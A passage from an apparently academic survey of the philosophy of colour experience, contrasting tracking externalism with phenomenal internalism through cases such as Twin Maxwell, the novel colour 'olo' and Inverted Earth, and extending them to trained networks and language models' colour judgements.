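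This gives the right answer about the grape, the ball and the leaf. But it doesn't explain what the reflectances in the "bluish" disjunction have in common, apart from looking bluish to people. Pautz also objects that the account doesn't extend to smell, which lacks a small set of basic qualities like the four hues. Byrne and Hilbert expect the same kind of theory to apply to all the senses.

Pautz argues that an artificial similarity relation, invented to fit the data, would not help either. He imagines Larry, who lives on an island where people see only black, white and grey and cannot smell anything. Larry learns to compare tastes and sounds, and then guesses that blue resembles purple more than green and that the smell of limonene resembles that of citral more than that of carvone. His guess seems true. If colours are reflectances and smells are chemical types, it can be true only if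 his word "resembles" stands for a relation that orders both groups correctly. Countless artificial relations do this, but nothing in Larry's life on the island could have made his word stand for one of them rather than one of the countless relations that order the groups wrongly.

### Similar colours and similar brain activity

The other half of Pautz's argument is that similarities among colours do match similarities in the brain, particularly in V4, an area about halfway along the visual pathway. Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which detects neural activity through changes in the blood, while people looked at different hues. Each hue produced its own pattern of activity across V4, and similar hues produced similar patterns. Pautz notes in *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?* that the patterns, ordered by similarity, form a circle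 like the hue circle.

Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, analysed recordings from single cells in two macaques. Brain scans had located "globs", patches about a millimetre across that respond strongly to colour. The analysis covered 300 cells inside the globs and 181 between them. The monkeys saw shapes in 135 colours, 45 at each of three levels of luminance, for a fifth of a second each. The researchers compared the cells' responses with CIELUV, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to match equal differences in appearance. Responses in both groups of cells correlated with this space, more strongly inside the globs. The researchers could also identify a hue accurately from the glob cells' responses, whatever its luminance.

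Optical imaging of the surface of macaque brains also supports Pautz. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* reports that a computer could identify from brain activity which of eight hues a monkey was seeing, and that its accuracy rose from the first visual area, V1, through V2 to V4. This evidence is weaker because a computer can learn to recognise eight patterns even if the most similar hues do not produce the most similar patterns.

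Some of the match in V4 may result from people judging the colours. According to *Population Code Dynamics in Categorical Perception*, Brouwer and Heeger found that while people were naming colours, V4 patterns were more alike for two colours in the same category, such as two greens, than for colours in different categories. *Neural Hierarchy of Color Categorization* reports a similar effect in a region known as V4a and attributes such effects in visual areas to signals from elsewhere in the brain during categorisation. If judging two colours to be alike makes their V4 patterns more alike, the match is weaker evidence that V4 determines how they look.

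The recordings also provide no evidence about reflectance, because Bohon and colleagues showed colours on a monitor, which emits light. Evidence that reflectances don't match how colours look must come from separate measurements of surfaces.

Pautz's argument against externalism depends on showing that experience matches the brain well and the world outside the head poorly. He warns that the fact that the brain changes whenever experience changes is no evidence against externalism, since tracking theorists also think that brain states differ when experiences do. Zhao considers the reply that the good match is a coincidence, because evolution could have given the same brain states the function of indicating other things. But similar matches occur in several senses, and it would be hard to believe that they are all coincidences. For example, the intensity of pain closely follows the firing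 rate of neurons in the brain area that registers touch.

### Maxwell and his twin

Pautz describes a second perceiver, Twin Maxwell, to show that the brain makes a difference of its own. Twin Maxwell belongs to a humanlike species whose brains evolved slightly different wiring behind the eyes. The grape and the leaf each put his V4 into the same state as Maxwell's. The ball puts it into a different state from Maxwell's, one more like his own state for the leaf than his state for the grape. He therefore sorts the ball with the leaf, while Maxwell sorts it with the grape. Yet the two men's states for the ball track exactly the same type of reflectance, just as words in two languages can stand for the same thing.

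Pautz thinks the ball most probably looks blue to Maxwell and greenish to his twin. Similarity in V4 has been a good guide to how alike colours look, and the way the two men sort the objects fits this conclusion. But if colours are reflectances and an experience represents the colour it tracks, the ball should look the same to both men.

| | The traveller, before and after fifty years | Maxwell and Twin Maxwell |
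|---|---|---|
| Brain states | same | different |
| Sorting of objects by similarity | same | different |
| Property tracked | different, if content shifts | same |
| Prediction of a tracking theory | colours look different | the ball looks the same |
| Evidence against the prediction | she notices no change | similarity in V4 and sorting |

Pautz, like Lycan, charges that Block assumes phenomenal internalism. His own case, Twin Maxwell, does not depend on that assumption or on anyone's long-term memory. Tracking theorists cannot say that one man's vision is being interfered with, as Tye says of the traveller wearing lenses, because both men's visual systems are working as they evolved to. Nor does it help to say that the ball has several colours, since by stipulation both men track the same one. Aydede's case of Sam and Eve has a similar form, but Pautz adds a neuroscientific reason to think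 that the two perceivers' experiences differ.

However, the case cannot show that phenomenal internalism is true, because that view is about internal duplicates, and Maxwell and his twin have different brains. An externalist could accept that the ball looks different to each of them and still hold that some internal duplicates have different experiences because their surroundings differ. The case does count against theories on which the tracked property alone determines how a colour looks.

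A tracking theorist could also ask whether the two men's brain states would track the same property. There is reason to doubt that such a case is possible for shapes. A species that responded to round things as if they were triangular would keep fumbling what it tried to grasp, so natural selection would probably remove the mismatch. But selection could favour a mismatch between the brain and the world for colour. Suppose a nutritious fruit and a poisonous fruit are almost the same greenish-blue, with nearly the same reflectance. A species might do better if the two fruits caused very different brain states.

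### Letting the brain choose the shade

Alex Byrne and Michael Tye defended externalism in *Qualia Ain't in the Head* (2006) by rejecting the third claim of the inconsistent triad, that phenomenal character is intrinsic to the subject. This kind of argument does not require any particular account of tracking. If the Twin Maxwell case refutes the covariation formula, an externalist can look for a different relation to the surroundings, perhaps one in which the brain plays a larger part.

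One such proposal is that tracking determines the general kind of quality a person experiences, and the structure of the brain state determines which quality of that kind it is. For example, a state in V4 might track the property of having some colour or other. The person then experiences the colour whose place among the colours best matches that state's place among her other brain states. On this theory, the ball can look blue to Maxwell and greenish to his twin. The theory is still externalist, because a brain that has never had any connection with colours would not experience them.

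The theory's implications for the traveller depend on how general the tracked property is. If her Z-oscillations track being coloured, they do so on both planets, and their place among her brain states never changes. The sky on Inverted Earth therefore keeps looking blue to her, and she is always wrong about its colour. But if the oscillations track being some shade of blue on Earth and come to track being some shade of yellow on Inverted Earth, the brain can select only among yellows, and the sky will come to look yellow to her. The problems about memory and the halfway point then return. Defenders also have to say what happens if two colours match a brain state equally well, as they could if colour space were symmetrical.

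Berger, in *A Defense of Holistic Representationalism*, gives structure an even larger role. Drawing on David Rosenthal's work, he starts from a creature's ability to tell colours apart, which psychologists can use to arrange the colours by similarity. The creature's perceptual states must have a matching arrangement. A state represents red because its place among those states corresponds to red's place among the colours, not because of a separate link between that state and red things. It follows that no creature could see only one colour, a possibility that tracking theories allow.

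This theory fits the evidence from V4 well, but it still raises the question of whether the traveller's lenses are part of her visual system. With the lenses in, she discriminates yellow things as she used to discriminate blue ones, so yellow takes blue's place in the arrangement. Without them, blue would keep that place. Berger identifies phenomenal character with representational content, so whether the lenses count as part of her visual system affects how the sky looks to her.

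Another way to include the brain is to identify a colour with an object's disposition to cause a certain brain state. The ball then has two different colours, one that Maxwell sees and one that his twin sees, and colours resemble each other to the extent that the brain states do. But Pautz points out that nobody tracks these dispositions. The ball's reflectance causes Maxwell's brain state, but its disposition to cause that state does not. Shoemaker, who defended a view of this kind, admitted that he had "no fully satisfactory answer" to how people represent such properties.

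### A better description of surfaces

Naïve realists hold that people who see a colour are directly aware of a quality in the world, and that this quality helps to make the experience what it is. They can respond that the mismatch comes from describing surfaces in the wrong terms. In his master's thesis, *Neural Dependence and Sensory–External Incongruence under Naïve Realism*, Cosson (2026) uses the same reflectance measurements as Pautz to look for a physical difference between unique hues, such as red and blue, and mixtures, such as purple. He constructs a reflectance curve for purple from the curves for red and blue, applies the same approach to orange, and compares the model with samples of purple, teal and lime.

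If purple's reflectance is a certain combination of red's and blue's, then purple is physically like blue in one respect. That would weaken Pautz's best-known example, though the mismatches in smell would remain. But a model fitted to known curves can succeed because it is flexible, so it would need testing on many more colours. The pattern it describes would also have to be one that the visual system responds to, and one that allows other species to group the same surfaces differently.

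Cosson also argues that naïve realists can accept that experience depends closely on the brain. On their view, brain activity makes a person aware of some of the qualities around her and not others. A change in her brain could therefore change how a colour looks by changing which quality she is aware of. The ball could then look different to Maxwell and his twin, provided it has both qualities. But this account makes naïve realism harder to test, because any dependence of experience on the brain would fit the theory.

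### A colour that no surface has

A tracking theory connects each colour experience with a property in the world, so experiences of colours that nothing has are a problem for it. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) produced such an experience in the laboratory, as described in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*. The human retina normally has three types of cone, labelled L, M and S for their sensitivity to long, middle and short wavelengths. The M cones' range overlaps with those of the others, so any ordinary light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L cones, S cones or both. The researchers tried to stimulate M cones alone.

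The researchers mapped the types of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small area away from the centre of each person's gaze. They then tracked the eye's movements with infrared light and fired about 100,000 pulses of laser light a second at chosen cones. Five people made 222 colour matches, using squares less than one degree across. Stimulating mainly M cones produced a very vivid blue-green, which the researchers named "olo". Nearly pure light of a single wavelength gives the most vivid colours in ordinary vision, but people could match olo with it only after adding white light to olo to make it paler. They rated olo's saturation at 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the matching single-wavelength lights. When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses at the wrong cones, people saw only the laser's ordinary colour.

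The experiment did not isolate the M cones completely. The researchers estimate that the target cells captured only a third of the light that cones absorbed, and neighbouring cones captured the rest. Still, the colour was outside the range that ordinary light can produce.

This is awkward for the view that colours are reflectances. No surface could look olo to human eyes in ordinary viewing, whatever its reflectance, because the light it reflected would stimulate other cones too. So no surface has caused the brain state in the past, and none would cause it in the conditions Tye's formula describes. Counting the laser apparatus as optimal conditions would make the experience represent a pattern of laser pulses, which is not what it seems to be about.

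A tracking theorist's best answer is that experience represents hue and saturation separately. People's brains have tracked blue-green hues and different degrees of saturation, so an experience could combine a familiar hue with a degree of saturation beyond any they have encountered, much as a speedometer can show a speed that no car has reached. Tracking theorists can allow this because, as Mendelovici (2012) notes in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, they need only claim that simple representations get their content from tracking. But a speedometer's scale continues beyond the car's top speed. If saturation is a physical property of surfaces, it is not clear that it continues to the degree that olo seems to have.

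Theories on which the brain selects the shade can explain olo more easily, as long as they allow for colours that nothing has. Phenomenal internalists expect a new brain state to produce a new experience, so they need no further explanation. But olo is not a direct test of internalism, because the laser changes what happens inside the person as well as what reaches the eye.

### Getting colours wrong all the time

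If nothing in the world, including reflectances, has the similarities that colours seem to have, colour vision might be wrong about everything. Mendelovici calls such a case reliable misrepresentation, in which a representation attributes a property to things that mostly lack it and makes the same mistake whenever the circumstances are the same. An exam can be reliable in this sense but test ability poorly, since its steady scores might really measure hours of preparation. Mendelovici argues that tracking theories make reliable misrepresentation practically impossible.

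Her argument starts from the conditions that every tracking theory uses to fix what a state represents. On one version, these are the conditions in which having the state helps an animal to survive or flourish. The state cannot be wrong in those conditions, because it represents whatever it responds to there. But reliable mistakes can be useful. A driver who always sees a particular car as red can find it in a car park by looking for red, even if nothing is really red. On this version of tracking, the driver's success would imply that the car really is red.

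Tracking theories allow some reliable misrepresentation. On Dretske's theory, for example, the traveller can be wrong about the sky all her life because conditions before her birth fixed the content of her experience. But a tracking theorist cannot easily allow the possibility Mendelovici has in mind, that people were already getting colours wrong in the conditions that fixed the content.

A tracking theorist might accept this result and take it as an argument that objects are coloured. But whether tomatoes are red seems to be a question about tomatoes, which a theory of mental representation should not settle in advance. The objection is especially serious for anyone persuaded by Pautz's argument about similarity, since Pautz concludes that nothing has the colours people see.

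### How a brain in a vat could see something round

Phenomenal internalism has a difficulty of its own, which concerns shape. Suppose that a brain forms by chance in a vat and, for five minutes, happens to be in the same state as the brain of someone looking at a tomato. It has no eyes, body or past. An internalist must say that its experience is exactly like the person's. Pautz argues that this has a surprising consequence:

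1. Nobody could have that experience without seeming to see something round.
2. So the brain in the vat represents roundness.
3. Nothing round has ever caused its states, and they have no function of indicating round things and guide no behaviour towards them.
4. So representing roundness does not consist in tracking it or in any other such physical relation to it.

Pautz supports the first step by comparing experiences with words. People could have used the word "round" to mean triangular, but it is hard to see how an experience exactly like that of seeing a tomato could be an experience of a triangular thing moving to the right.

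Block's mental paint does not solve the problem, since he would still have to say what makes an arrangement of it round. Morgan's feature maps are more promising, but a defender would have to explain why cells that the brain treats as neighbours make things look close together in space, rather than close in pitch or time.

Tracking theorists avoid the difficulty by denying that the lone brain has any such experience. Pautz thinks the best argument for externalism is that colours and shapes appear together, so if tracking explains how people see shapes, one might expect it to explain how they see colours too. But he thinks the evidence about colour and smell favours internalism, and that an internalist about those qualities has reason to be one about shape as well. He accepts that visual representation is not reducible to any physical relation, but proposes that brain states ground it. The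 drawback is that nothing about a pattern of neural activity seems to explain why it should ground the representation of roundness rather than of some other shape.

### Mirrors, doubled planets and stretched plates

Spatial versions of Inverted Earth make the two camps easier to compare on this point. Suppose a traveller wearing goggles that swap left and right goes to a planet that is the mirror image of Earth. The streets look normal, but a cup that appears on her left is really on her right, and she misses when she reaches for it. To stop her noticing, surgeons would also have to cross the nerves between her brain and the two sides of her body. The colour-inverting lenses required no such surgery, because seeing the sky as blue does not guide anyone's hand in a particular direction.

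A causal covariation theorist would say that after many years the cup looks to be on her right, where it is. An internalist would say that it still looks to be on her left. The internalist's claim is harder to accept here than the claim that the yellow sky looks blue, because she reaches to the right and picks up the cup every time. The internalist can answer that the movement feels to her like reaching to the left, so her experiences of sight and touch agree with each other and are both wrong.

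At least one spatial version of the thought experiment is compatible with both internalism and representationalism. On Doubled Earth, everything, including the people, is twice as large as on Earth. A table there may look just as a table does on Earth, and both experiences can be accurate if vision represents size in relation to the perceiver's body.

Shape is a harder case than colour. In El Greco World, named after the painter of elongated figures, everything is twice as tall as its counterpart on Earth. Objects change shape as they turn, but rulers and people do too, so nobody there notices. An upright plate is really an ellipse, although it is as tall as it is wide by local measurements. If the inhabitants' brains work like ours, an internalist will probably say the plate looks round to them. Pautz's first step then implies that nearly all their experiences of shape are mistaken. A tracking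 theorist can say they see the ellipse accurately, but has to accept that it looks elliptical to people who measure, describe and handle it as if it were round.

Chalmers's approach to colour suggests a way to avoid both results. Perhaps an experience of roundness is accurate, by ordinary standards, when an object has whatever property normally causes such experiences. The plate could then look round to people in El Greco World without misleading them. Chalmers also suggests that the perfect roundness people seem to see may not exist even in our world, because modern physics may not include space as we experience it. If so, tracking theorists cannot explain the experience of that roundness by saying that round things cause people's brain states.

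Someone persuaded by both of Pautz's arguments might hold that the brain determines how colours look and the world determines how shapes look. But when a person sees a tomato, the red seems to fill the round area exactly. This view would have to explain how a colour that depends only on the brain comes to fill a shape that depends on the world.

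## Artificial systems with other sensors and training environments

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any artificial system has experiences. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that combines confidence in rival theories of consciousness with evidence about how a system works. For current language models, the resulting probability of a capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They stress that this range shows how much the assumptions matter and is not an empirical estimate. They also discuss Block's "meat hypothesis", that consciousness depends on both the computations and the biological mechanisms that carry them out in people. If so, a computer could perform every computation a brain does without experiencing anything.

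The Inverted Earth thought experiment raises the question of whether an artificial system's environment would help to fix what its colour experiences were like, if it had any. An engineer can copy a network exactly and connect the copies to different environments, which nobody can do with a brain.

### Two networks and a hue rotation

The following example is an illustration, not a published experiment. A digital image records each point as three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue light. To rotate every hue by 180 degrees, reflect each number about the average of the three. In matrix form, a point x becomes x′ = Px, where

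P = (2/3)J − I.

J is the three-by-three matrix of ones, and I is the identity matrix. P changes a dull red, (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), to a dull blue-green, (0.33, 0.53, 0.53). It leaves greys unchanged, and applying it twice restores the original image.

Suppose the Earth network learns to label ordinary images, while the inverted network learns from the same images with their hues rotated. The labels are the same, so "blue" goes with the sky in both sets, as it does on Inverted Earth. Each network's first layer multiplies the three numbers by a matrix of weights, W for the Earth network and W′ for the inverted one. If W′ starts out as WPᵀ and all the other weights start out the same, then

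W′x′ = WPᵀPx = Wx,

because PᵀP = I. The first layers therefore pass on the same numbers, and all later activations match. For example, a unit with weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) gives 0.2 for the dull red. Its counterpart in the inverted network has weights (−1, 0.5, 0.5) and gives 0.2 for the dull blue-green.

Training preserves the match. In plain gradient descent, each step changes the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error. Let g be the gradient of the error with respect to the first layer's output, which is the same in both networks because everything after that layer is the same. The gradient is gxᵀ for W and gx′ᵀ = gxᵀPᵀ for W′. With a step size of η, the new weights are

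W′ − ηgx′ᵀ = (W − ηgxᵀ)Pᵀ.

So the inverted network's new first-layer weights are again the Earth network's new weights multiplied by Pᵀ. The same is true after every step, provided the networks receive corresponding images in the same order.

Engineers usually begin with random weights. If they draw these independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the matched start, WPᵀ, is exactly as probable as W, because P is a rotation.

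The rotation turns pure red, (1, 0, 0), into (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67), and no screen can show a negative amount of light. Halving the saturation of every image before the rotation solves this, because each new number is then the average of the other two original numbers. Pure red then becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5). The match is only approximate with training methods that adjust the step size separately for each weight, such as Adam.

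### What each theory implies about the networks

Let Z now be the state that a later layer enters when the Earth network receives an image of a blue sky. The inverted network enters Z when it receives an image of a yellow sky. The table shows what each theory implies if such systems can have experiences.

| Theory | What Z represents in the Earth network | What Z represents in the inverted network | Are the experiences alike? |
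|---|---|---|---|
| Causal covariation | blue | yellow | no |
| Evolutionary function, if training gives states sensory functions | blue | yellow | no |
| Evolutionary function, if only natural selection does | nothing | nothing | there are none |
| Long-arm functionalism (Harman) | blue | yellow | no |
| Short-arm functionalism | left open | left open | yes, if the inner role begins after the first layer |
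| Phenomenal internalism | left open | left open | yes, if the first layer is outside the system |

The last two verdicts are conditional because W and W′ differ. An engineer could remove the difference by giving both networks the weights W and having the inverted network's camera apply P to each image before the network receives it. The networks would then be exact copies, and the camera would play the same role as the traveller's lenses. Tye counted the lenses as interference because they alter the natural state of the eyes. But digital cameras routinely apply an adjustable matrix to their sensor readings, so it is hard to say which setting is natural.

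The Earth network can also stand in for the traveller. After training, an engineer fixes its weights, fits the converting camera and sends it to Inverted Earth. If training gave Z the function of indicating blue, Z still has that function there. On the causal covariation theory, Z might eventually come to represent yellow, even though no weights have changed.

Software also makes it unclear whose surroundings count, since copies of one network can run on both Earth and Inverted Earth. According to Chandaria and colleagues, Chalmers distinguished several things a language model's user might be talking to, including the model, a copy on particular hardware, and a "thread" tied to one conversation. If the subject of experience is the model, its surroundings include both planets and Z correlates with both colours, as Morag's brain states did. If the subject is a single copy, two copies with the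 same weights and inputs can have different experiences. If the subject is a thread, it may last only minutes, so theorists who think content takes years to shift cannot apply that rule to it.

### Whether training confers functions

Dretske's theory requires states to have functions, and a network has no ancestors to inherit them from. Its states might still acquire functions if training is enough like natural selection. Suppose state Z helps the Earth network distinguish skies from grey walls. Training preserves the weights that produce Z because they reduce errors when something blue is in the image. So Z's usefulness explains why the network has it, much as an animal's trait can exist because it helped the animal's ancestors.

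Natural selection works on a population in which some variants leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent adjusts a single network, and the direction of each step depends on how the error *would* change if the weights were slightly different, so no rival variant has to exist. Philosophers who think that functions require reproduction can therefore deny that training confers any, while those who require only that a state's useful effects explain its presence can accept that it does. Dretske and Papineau have reason to accept it, because both allow that learning within a lifetime can be a kind of selection.

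Even then, the network might have no experiences on Dretske's theory, because he holds that experience depends on inherited functions and that concepts come from learned ones. Training resembles evolution because it builds a sensory system from random connections, but it resembles learning because it happens to one individual. If training counts as evolution, Z could be an experience of blue, but if it counts as learning, the network might have something like beliefs about colour without any colour experience. A network whose random starting weights happened to equal the trained ones would, like Swampman, represent nothing, even though it labelled images as well as the trained network.

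It is also unclear which functions training would give a network's states. Responding to yellow helps a network learn to label bananas only because bananas are yellow, so its "yellow" state arguably has the function of indicating bananas. Perhaps the purposes of the people who chose the labels determine the function, as a maker's purposes determine what a thermometer is for. On Inverted Earth, those people mean yellow by "blue", so Z would represent yellow there. But what Z represents would then depend partly on what the labellers meant, as the content of human vision does not.

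Other theories of mental states do not appeal to functions of this kind. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply theories of belief and desire to language agents, programs that combine a language model with a memory and a way of planning. On some of these theories, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. One agent in the simulated town of Smallville had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think such behaviour would be hard to explain without mentioning the goal.

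By this standard, a robot controlled by the inverted network might well believe that yellow things are in front of it, since it finds and fetches yellow things. This does not settle what its *experiences* would represent. Dretske attributes the same belief to the traveller, who also picks out yellow things successfully, but he thinks her experience represents blue.

### Simulated systems in different environments

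In *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024), Mayner, Juel and Tononi compared simulated systems in several environments. They used integrated information theory, which holds that a conscious system is a set of physical units whose causal powers over one another cannot be reduced to those of its parts. Groups of units constrain the past and future states of other units in the system. These constraints and their overlaps form the system's cause–effect structure, which includes nothing outside the system. According to the theory, this structure fully accounts for what the experience is like.

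Their systems, B1 and B2, each have 13 units that are either on or off. Eight units copy a row of eight inputs, four each detect patterns across five neighbouring units, and the last one switches on when any of those four does. B1 responds to runs of two or three active inputs, and B2 to runs of one or three.

The researchers presented a run of three active inputs to B1 in three environments. In the first, a process in the environment produced such runs. In the second, each process activated two neighbouring inputs, and two of these pairs sometimes overlapped to make a run of three. In the third, the inputs were random. B1 entered the same state and had the same cause–effect structure each time. According to the theory, its experience was identical in all three environments, although only the first contained a cause of runs of three for the experience to represent.

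This illustrates phenomenal internalism but is not evidence for it, because the theory already identifies what an experience is like with a structure inside the system. The calculation had to give the same result once B1 was in the same state. Even a tracking theorist might agree that the content was the same, if B1's state represents the pattern of inputs and not the process that produces them.

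Mayner and colleagues also compared two networks, B1 and B2, in which a run of three active inputs produced exactly the same activity. Integrated information theory still assigns them different experiences. They differ only in how their units would have responded to other inputs, since B1's pattern detectors would also have responded to a run of two and B2's to a single active input. On this theory, then, matching activations are not enough for matching experiences. The Earth and inverted networks described above have the same weights after the first layer, so their later units would also respond alike to other signals. But signals in the Earth and inverted networks travel only forwards, and the theory denies experience to any such network. B1 and B2 have feedback and sideways connections. The theory also applies to physical units, so assessing a network running on a computer would require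 examining the computer's circuits.

The environment still has a role on this account. A stimulus triggers an experience, and the researchers measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the stimulus caused each unit's state. In one example, the unit that signals a run scored 0.83. They also measured how well each system matched an environment, by comparing the variety of structures triggered by stimuli from that environment with the variety triggered by random stimuli. Over 32 trials of four stimuli each, B1 did better in an environment with runs of two and three, and B2 in one with runs of one and three. The researchers expect evolution and learning to produce such matches, but they wired these systems by hand. They also assumed, without checking every state, that each system was irreducible in the way the theory requires. If they are right about evolution and learning, an environment can explain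 why a system can have certain experiences without being part of those experiences. Phenomenal internalists already accept this about people.

### Robot bodies and unfamiliar sensors

Chandaria and colleagues describe a group of theories that give the environment a larger role, because they hold that experience depends on how a whole agent interacts with its surroundings. Noë's theory of colour is one of them. On such a theory, a bat would experience a tomato differently from a person, because the tomato's echo varies with the bat's wingbeats and the rate of its calls. Chandaria and colleagues say these theories also predict that what a machine's experiences were like would depend on whether it was a humanoid robot, a car or a swarm of tiny robots, but they don't present this as their own conclusion.

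The hue rotation does not obviously change how a robot interacts with its surroundings. When the robot with the inverted network turns its head, the numbers reaching the network's later layers change exactly as they would in the Earth network. If only the pattern of these changes matters, the two robots' experiences are alike, as internalists also conclude, but if the colours of the surfaces count as part of the interaction, the experiences differ.

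*From S3Q Theory to Implementation* (Grinberg, Schleisman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for an agent that learns by acting in the world. The agent stores each object it detects as a fixed-length list of numbers for features such as shape, position and colour. The paper uses "quale" for any processed feature that matters to the agent's goals and is directly available to its model of the world, but leaves open whether such an agent would have experiences. Two of these agents in complementary worlds could store identical lists. The definition does not settle whether they would then have the same qualia, because their processed features would be the same but come from surfaces of different colours.

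The design also lets the agent identify its own body as the object whose behaviour is most closely tied to its motor commands. This method does not help decide whether the traveller's lenses are part of her. Their counterpart in the agent, a converter inside the camera, never appears as an object in the image, so the method would not classify it.

The hue-rotation argument does not depend on three channels or human colours. Imagine two drones with identical networks and weights, whose cameras record red, green, blue and heat. The second drone's camera swaps the blue and heat channels, so a warm surface puts its network into the state that a blue surface causes in the first drone's network. According to the causal covariation theory, that state represents blue in the first drone and warmth in the second. An internalist would expect the two drones' experiences to be alike, if they have any.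 We cannot learn from either theory what it would be like to see heat in this way. A covariation theorist can identify the property that the drone detects, and an internalist can describe only how the drone's inner states resemble and differ from one another.

A human version is a harder case for the covariation theory. Suppose that someone wears goggles for fifty years that make warm surfaces look red and cool surfaces blue. If the goggles count as part of her visual system, the theory implies that her X-oscillations come to represent warmth. A representationalist who accepts this must say that warm things stop looking red to her and start to look some other way. In the traveller's case, the representationalist could at least say that the sky would come to look yellow. Here the representationalist cannot say how warm things would look, because no one knows what it is like to *see* warmth.

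### Colour from text alone

A language model trained only on text has no camera to convert. The people of Inverted Earth already use inverted colour words, so they write that the sky is blue and ripe tomatoes are red, as people on Earth do. Physics books would differ because they give the wavelengths of light, and words such as "brown" would cause the trouble described earlier. Apart from these, the two planets could produce identical text. Training on that text in the same way, from the same initial weights, would produce the same model on both planets.

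An externalist about meaning can say that "blue" refers to a different colour in each model, because each learned the word from a different community. This explanation is less helpful for experience, because the models' inner states correlate directly with words and only indirectly with blue or yellow things. A covariation theorist who wants to attribute colour content to those states has to explain why the coloured things, which are the more distant cause, matter more than the words.

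Large language models learn which colours people find similar. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli, and used the results to set a lower bound on how much information about perception language contains. For colour, the models' ratings correlated with people's at up to about 0.8.

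A high correlation can arise when groups of colours, such as reds and greens, roughly match but individual shades do not. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) therefore applied a stricter test in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They had similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness for pairs drawn from 93 colours. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs from 0 to 7, identifying each colour by its hex code, a string of characters that specifies a colour on a screen.

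The researchers then ignored the colours' names and looked for the pairing of items between two sets of ratings that best preserved the differences within each set. If D<sub>ij</sub> is the difference between colours *i* and *j* in one set and D′<sub>kl</sub> the difference between *k* and *l* in the other, the method chooses weights Γ to minimise

Σ (D<sub>ij</sub> − D′<sub>kl</sub>)² Γ<sub>ik</sub>Γ<sub>jl</sub>.

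The method pairs colour *i* with colour *k* when Γ<sub>ik</sub> is large. The researchers waited until after this step to check how many colours it had paired with themselves. The rate expected by chance is 1.08 per cent.

| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours paired correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB, a colour space modelled on human vision | 0.71 | 4.3% |
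| RGB, the red, green and blue values of a screen | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red–green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's training may have included images, so its result does not show what a model can learn from text alone. GPT-3.5 is a better test, and it did only modestly well, though the colours it mismatched were usually similar. Kawakita and colleagues say it is unclear whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do, because they could examine only its answers. Other researchers have looked inside text-only models and found parts of the structure of a standard colour space, according to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026).

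The table also shows why such a match is poor evidence of experience. People with red–green colour blindness have colour experiences, yet their similarity ratings match those of people with typical vision far less closely than GPT-4's do. The philosopher Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, also denies that matching similarity ratings shows that language models consciously experience colours. The match also cannot show which colours a model represents, because the method uses only the differences between the colours in each pair. A model built from Inverted Earth's text would give the same ratings and match people's judgements just as well.

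Tests of how closely networks trained on captioned images match human colour judgements have given mixed results. *Beyond Color Geometry* describes a comparison of sixteen networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, in which CLIP, a network of this kind, came closest to people's similarity judgements. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 such models on a vocabulary of 100 words and found that many of their colour choices were well outside the range of human agreement. The results depended heavily on how people had selected the training data. If the structure of inner states determines how colours look, as Pautz's argument suggests for brains, a machine's training data could affect its colour experience by changing that structure, which phenomenal internalists can also accept.

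### Why a machine's reports are weak evidence

The traveller's failure to notice a change is evidence only because people's reports are normally connected with what their experience is like. Externalists accept this connection but deny that her reports would reflect a change caused by her surroundings alone.

No one has established a connection between language models' reports of colour experience and any actual experience. A model may produce the sentence "The sky looks blue to me, as it always has" because people have written many similar sentences. It could produce the same words whether it had a constant experience of blue, an experience that had changed, or no experience at all. If the sentence is equally probable in each case, it is not evidence for one over the others.

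Adding a camera to a language model would not settle whether its reports are good evidence about colour experience. Suppose the Earth and inverted networks each pass their activations to the same language model. Their reports match because their activations do. The traveller and her twin also give matching reports because their brains are alike, so the match alone does not make machine reports worse evidence than human ones. But Block can support the traveller's report with what is known about people's ability to notice changes in their experience, and nobody has comparable evidence about machines.

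Memory makes comparison over time even harder. Molyneux speculated that the human mind stores past experiences as descriptions, and the Smallville agents actually work this way. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that these agents record their observations as sentences in a "memory stream". An agent that had stored "The sky looked blue" on Earth could compare that sentence with a new one on Inverted Earth and find no difference, even if "blue" now stood for yellow. It would have no earlier image or experience to check the words against.

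If a model trained on text without any talk about experience reported that colours looked different after someone adjusted its camera, imitation would be a less likely explanation. But the report might show only that the model could detect a change in its inputs. And if the adjustment cancelled a change in the surroundings, as the traveller's lenses do, the model would have no change in the signal to report.

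Nonverbal tests also have limits. In a hue cancellation experiment, an observer adds coloured lights to a test light until the mixture looks grey. Vision scientists have used the amounts of light added to infer how the brain combines signals from the eye into opponent pairs such as red and green. *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments* (2023) applies the procedure to artificial networks and finds that the results do not reveal how a network represents colours internally. A machine that matched human behaviour on this test could still code colours quite differently from a human brain.
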